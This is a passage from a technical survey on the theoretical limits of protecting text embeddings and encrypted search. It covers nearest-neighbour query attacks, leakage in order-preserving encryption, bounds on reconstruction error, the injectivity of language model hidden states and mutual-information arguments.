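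Many search services return only the closest document, without comparisons. Black and So (2026), in *Learning Nearest-Neighbor Maps from Adaptive Queries*, ask how many queries an attacker needs to recover a hidden set of n points exactly when each query returns the closest hidden point. The attacker may query any location in an allowed region and base each query on earlier answers.

The result depends on the kissing number κ, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 in the plane, 12 in three dimensions and 196,560 in 24 dimensions, and it grows exponentially with dimension. Black and So prove that 2nκ queries are always enough, and that an attacker needs roughly nκ/2 in some regions.

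The attack behind the upper limit works by elimination. If a query q returns a hidden point x that the attacker already knows, no hidden point is closer to q than x is, so the attacker can rule out a ball around q. With at most κ well-chosen queries, the attacker either finds a new point or rules out the whole area in which x is the closest known point. Each hidden point requires at most two such rounds of queries, one to find it and one to rule out the area around it.

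How hard hidden points are to recover depends strongly on the shape of the region. In a solid ball, even two points can be infeasible to recover. Suppose one is at the centre and the other is in a random direction on the surface. The centre is closer to every query that points more than 60 degrees away from that direction, and in high dimensions almost all directions are that far away, so nearly every query returns the centre.

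When all the points lie on the surface of a sphere, each one is the top result for some query. To find hidden points, the attacker picks a random direction in which all the known points score the same, then queries that direction and its opposite. Any hidden point outside the flat space through the known points will score higher than they do in one of the two queries, so the system returns a new point. Finding two hidden points takes at most 31 queries, whatever the number of dimensions.

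The table shows the results for embeddings with d dimensions and, in the last column, with 384 dimensions. The lower bounds omit constant factors.

| Region | Hidden points | Queries needed | With d = 384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any region | n | at most 2nκ | at most about n × 2¹⁵⁵ |
| Surface of a sphere | 2 | at most 31 | at most 31 |
| Solid ball | 2 | at least about 2^(0.2075d) | at least about 2⁸⁰ |
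| Cone | n | at least about n × 2^(0.0156d) | at least about 64n |

Embeddings scaled to length 1 lie on a sphere, where small collections are easy to recover. For large collections, the upper bound on the sphere is again exponential in the number of dimensions. The lower bounds cover the ball, the cone and some specially constructed regions but not the sphere, so they don't show that a large collection of unit-length embeddings is safe.

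All these results assume that each answer contains the hidden point's full coordinates. A real search service returns a text or an identifier. If it returns the text, the attacker can embed it to get the coordinates. If it returns only an identifier, the attacker learns less, so the lower limits still hold, but the attacks behind the upper limits no longer work. The 31-query attack, for example, needs the coordinates of each point it finds to choose its next direction.

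The lower bounds also assume that the attacker has no prior knowledge of where the hidden points are. In the ball, the second point's direction is completely random. Real embeddings cluster by subject, though, and an attacker with a reference corpus has to consider only the regions where the corpus's texts lie.

### Encryption that reveals order

Order-preserving encryption is meant to reveal the order of the encrypted numbers but nothing else about them. If salaries are encrypted this way, a higher salary always gets a higher encrypted value, so a server can find everyone who earns between two amounts without seeing any salary.

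*Order-Preserving Symmetric Encryption* (Boldyreva, Chenette and colleagues, 2009) defines a test for whether encryption reveals only the order of the numbers. The attacker submits two lists of numbers that are in the same order, the system encrypts one, and the attacker has to tell which. If the encryption reveals only the order, the attacker can do no better than guess.

They proved that practical schemes can't pass. If there are M possible values and each encrypted value has k bits, an attacker who has only three numbers encrypted can achieve an advantage of at least

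1 − 2k/(M − 1)

For 32-bit numbers encrypted as 64-bit numbers, the advantage is above 0.9999999, where 0 means guessing and 1 means certainty. The limit drops to zero only when each encrypted number is about two billion bits (268 megabytes) long.

Suppose the attacker submits the lists (1, 500, 501) and (500, 501, 1,000), where 500 and 501 are a randomly chosen pair of consecutive values. The wide gap comes first in one list and last in the other, so the attacker guesses which list was encrypted by checking which gap is wider after encryption. For (1, 500, 501), the guess is wrong only if the encrypted values rise at least as much from 500 to 501 as from 1 to 500. Each such jump at least doubles the total rise, so a range of k bits has room for only about k jumps. The same reasoning applies to the other list, counting down from the top. If k is much smaller than M, a randomly chosen step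 is almost never a jump.

The leak is also large in practice. Boldyreva, Chenette and O'Neill (2011), in *Order-Preserving Encryption Revisited*, analysed a function chosen at random from all order-preserving functions, the ideal that practical schemes imitate. Such a function usually stays close to a straight line, so an encrypted value's position in its range shows roughly where the original lies. An attacker can almost always place the original within a window of 8√M values, where M is the number of possible originals. For 32-bit numbers, that is about 0.01% of the range. Distances between originals leak to the same precision. The exact value stays hidden if the originals are uniformly random, but Boldyreva and colleagues warn that real data rarely are.

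They also proposed adding the same secret offset to every number before encryption, wrapping around at the end of the range. This completely hides where the values lie, but an attacker who knows one number and its encrypted form can remove the extra protection. A secret rotation of text embeddings fails in the same way, although the attacker needs more known pairs.

The 2009 theorem covers only schemes that always encrypt a number in the same way and compare the encrypted values as ordinary numbers. Segev and Shahaf explain in *Ciphertext Expansion in Limited-Leakage Order-Preserving Encryption* that a scheme can instead include a special public procedure for comparing encrypted values. One such construction reveals only the order of the numbers, but it is largely theoretical. Boldyreva and colleagues showed in 2011 that a more practical scheme can do nearly as well if the owner knows the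 entire collection before choosing the key.

A compromise by Chenette and colleagues reveals the order of two numbers and the position of the first bit where they differ. Segev and Shahaf proved that, if the server compares these encrypted values as ordinary numbers, 80-bit security requires each one to be about 80 times as long as the original. A 32-bit number then takes about 2,560 bits, whereas 51 bits are enough with a special comparison procedure.

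### From order to nearest neighbours

Yao and colleagues extended the argument from order to search. They showed that if a server can find a query's exact nearest neighbour using only the encrypted query and the encrypted documents, it can also work out the order of the numbers that were encrypted.

Suppose a server stores encrypted records of the points 0, 10, 18, 24 and 28 on a line. Because the gaps shrink, each point's nearest neighbor is the next larger point, except that the nearest to 28 is 24. The server uses a stored record as a query, uses the result as the next query, and counts the steps until the results alternate between the last two points. A record that takes more steps must hold a smaller number. Ordinary encryption security requires that encrypted values reveal nothing about which is larger, so no scheme that allows these searches can provide it.

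Yao and colleagues also conclude that such a scheme can't even meet the weaker standard of revealing only the order, but their argument doesn't support this. The 2009 theorem they rely on covers only numerical comparison, while their definition of order-preserving encryption allows any public comparison procedure, including the kind that does meet the standard.

The proof applies only if the server can use a stored record as a query. ASPE and DCE, the two schemes that encrypt queries and documents differently, don't allow this. The proof also requires exact nearest neighbours, which the DCPE scheme of Fuchsbauer and colleagues doesn't provide.

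A third option is to let the client finish the search. In Yao and colleagues' own design, the server returns an encrypted group of records that is certain to contain the nearest neighbour, and the client decrypts the group and finds the neighbour. They built it only for one- or two-dimensional data, because the map of which point is closest to each location becomes too complex in higher dimensions.

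### Guaranteed reconstruction error

Some theorems limit how accurately any attacker can reconstruct the input. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, study encoders that convert private data into a form a remote server can use. They cite a proof by Carlini and colleagues that no such encoding can be useful and also make different inputs hard to tell apart. This rules out a strong differential-privacy guarantee for a useful encoding, so they aim for the weaker goal of making precise reconstruction impossible.

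The analysis starts from Fisher information, which measures how strongly the encoder's output responds to a small change in the input, relative to the noise in the output. If the output hardly responds to changes in some direction, nobody can recover the input's position along that direction from the output alone. An attacker who knows what typical inputs look like may still be able to guess it, so the calculation includes this knowledge too.

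Let λ₁ to λ_d measure how much the output and the attacker's prior knowledge together reveal along each of d directions. An earlier theorem by Maeng and colleagues guarantees that the average squared error per number is at least

d / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)

Hwang and colleagues raise this to

(1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ + … + 1/λ_d) / d

The two formulas agree when all the λ values are equal. With two directions and values of 100 and 1, the earlier formula guarantees an error of at least 0.02, and the new one at least 0.505. The earlier figure is lower because the well-preserved direction outweighs the nearly lost one. A further version, for encoders that add no noise, guarantees some error if the encoder ignores the same directions for every input, and otherwise gives no guarantee.

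Both formulas hold against an attacker who knows the encoder and the data distribution and has unlimited computing power. But they require inputs that vary smoothly, and Hwang and colleagues tested them on images, adding a little noise to meet this requirement. Text consists of separate tokens and can't change by a tiny amount, so the formulas could apply to a text defence only if the original embedding is treated as the input and the protected embedding as the output.

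A guaranteed error in the embedding doesn't guarantee that the text stays private. Suppose the 768 numbers of an embedding were independent and normally distributed, with a typical length of 1. If an operator adds noise with σ = 0.01 to each number, the noisy embedding is about 0.28 from the original. By the formula, no attacker can get closer than about 0.27 on average, which removes only 7% of the squared error. Real embeddings are less random, so the DAEI denoiser removed far more. Most of the noise remained, yet DAEI recovered much of the text.

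Squared error is a poor measure of leaked meaning because it counts all directions equally. A reconstruction with high squared error can still reveal a patient's diagnosis, and one with low squared error can get it wrong. Hwang and colleagues therefore extend their bounds to errors measured by a similarity model, such as one that scores how alike two images look. A sentence encoder could serve as the similarity model for text.

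The extended bound stays high if the encoder discards the information the similarity model measures. If the encoder preserves that information, only the noise protects it, and the bound approaches zero as the noise does. An encoder for semantic search has to preserve meaning, so a bound on errors in meaning would depend almost entirely on how much noise the operator adds.

The value of any such guarantee also depends on what the attacker could already guess. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, study what a model trained with differential privacy reveals about its training records. They divide the attacker's guaranteed minimum error by the error of the best guess made without the model, so a ratio of 1 means the attacker gained nothing. The guarantee weakens as the model reveals more and as the data become more predictable. They don't test embeddings,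 but a reference corpus would weaken a text defence's guarantee in the same way, because the attacker would start with little uncertainty about the text.

### Distinct inputs and easy inversion

Some results seem to show that inversion is unavoidable. A language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each token. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state at the last token. The proof covers models that read text from left to right and start training from random parameters. The hidden state varies so smoothly with the parameters that two prompts can share one only on an infinitely thin set of parameter settings. Random initialisation has zero probability of landing in this set, and ordinary training doesn't move the model into it. The researchers also compared billions of pairs of prompts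 on six models and found no two with the same hidden state.

If different texts have different embeddings, each embedding has only one correct text, but there may be no quick way to find it. A good cryptographic hash also practically never gives two texts the same value, yet recovering an unknown text from its hash is infeasible unless the attacker can guess the text.

The paper includes a fast recovery method, but it requires the hidden states at every position. The state at the first token depends only on that token, so the attacker can try each token in the vocabulary until one matches. The attacker then does the same for the second token, and so on, so the work grows only in proportion to the length of the text. This token-by-token search isn't possible with a single stored embedding. The researchers say that recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave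 an efficient method to future work.

Other work also shows that the extra states help. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) exactly recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts from the hidden states of GPT-2, an older language model, taking about 27 seconds per token. The method from the injectivity paper recovered all of 100 such prompts, taking 0.65 seconds per token. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the advantage over attacks like vec2text to having one vector for each token, which lets them solve for one token at a time.

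The proof also doesn't cover many text encoders, because many average the states of all the tokens instead of using only the last token's state, and many process the text in both directions. Nor does it hold after rounding, which can make two slightly different vectors identical.

Heavy rounding also gives the defender a small guarantee that some long texts will share an embedding. An embedding of 768 numbers with 8 bits each has 6,144 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 30,000 can carry up to 14.9 bits, so texts longer than about 413 tokens can't all have different embeddings. For a 256-bit code, like those *Pointing the Way* uses for queries, the limit is 17 tokens. But people write only a tiny fraction of all possible sequences, so a short code may still be enough to tell real passages apart.

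### Usefulness and leakage

Another argument starts from mutual information, the measure of leakage that Eguard's filter is trained to reduce, here counted in bits. Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Schatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, consider a user whose device runs the first layers of a language model and sends the result to a server, which runs the rest. If x is the prompt, A is what the device sends and y is the next word that the server should predict, then

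I(A; y) ≤ I(A; x)

The device computes A from the prompt alone, so A can't contain more information about the next word than about the prompt. Noorbakhsh and colleagues summarise this by saying that usefulness can't exceed leakage.

The inequality is correct, and it also applies to search if y stands for the documents that a query should find. But it rules out very little. Identifying one document in a million takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, while a 32-token passage can contain up to about 476 bits. The inequality therefore allows a protected embedding that is useful for search and leaks less than a twentieth of the text. It doesn't show that such an embedding exists. A random 20-bit label would also identify a document, but no query could find it, because the label is unrelated to the document's content.

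Noorbakhsh and colleagues also prove a limit on exact recovery. If all texts are equally likely, any attacker's chance of success is at most

(I(A; x) + 1) / log₂(number of possible texts)

With 20 bits of leakage and all possible 32-token passages, the formula limits the attacker's success probability to 21/476, or 4.4%. If the attacker knows that the text is one of a million candidates, the limit becomes 21/20, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Twenty bits can be enough to pick the right text from a million candidates, but they help very little if the attacker has to reconstruct the text without a candidate list.

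Noorbakhsh and colleagues also prove that a filter doesn't reduce leakage if it changes embeddings in a fixed, reversible way, because its output contains exactly as much information as the original. In their experiments, an attack model trained together with such a filter recovered only about 50% of the tokens, but a new attacker trained afterwards on the same filter's output recovered more than 85%. Eguard's low recovery rates may likewise understate what a new attacker could recover. Noorbakhsh and colleagues' own filter passes the data through a layer with fewer numbers, which forces some information loss.

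### Approximate ranking for a limited set of queries

None of these results covers the usual task of a text search system, which is to put roughly the right documents near the top for its users' typical questions. The geometric results need exact scores, or many noisy ones, for queries in many independent directions. The theorems on order and nearest neighbours assume that the server finds exact answers by itself. Carlini and colleagues' proof rules out hiding all differences between inputs, but a company may want to hide only some of them. Black and So list nearest-neighbour systems that give approximate or occasionally wrong answers as an open question.

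A company's support staff, for example, may search only for technical faults. If their queries covered only 50 of an embedding's 384 directions, exact scores for all of them would reveal only the part of each embedding in those 50 directions. A store that kept just that part would answer those queries exactly, and it could not reveal anything contained only in the other directions. How much the stored part would reveal about the customer who reported the fault depends on the encoder and the texts, so geometry alone cannot determine it.

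Real queries don't fall so neatly into a few directions. In the encoders that Nouyep and colleagues tested, the embeddings varied along well over a hundred directions. A proof for approximate search would have to specify which queries the system must answer, how many mistakes it may make and which facts about the texts it must hide.
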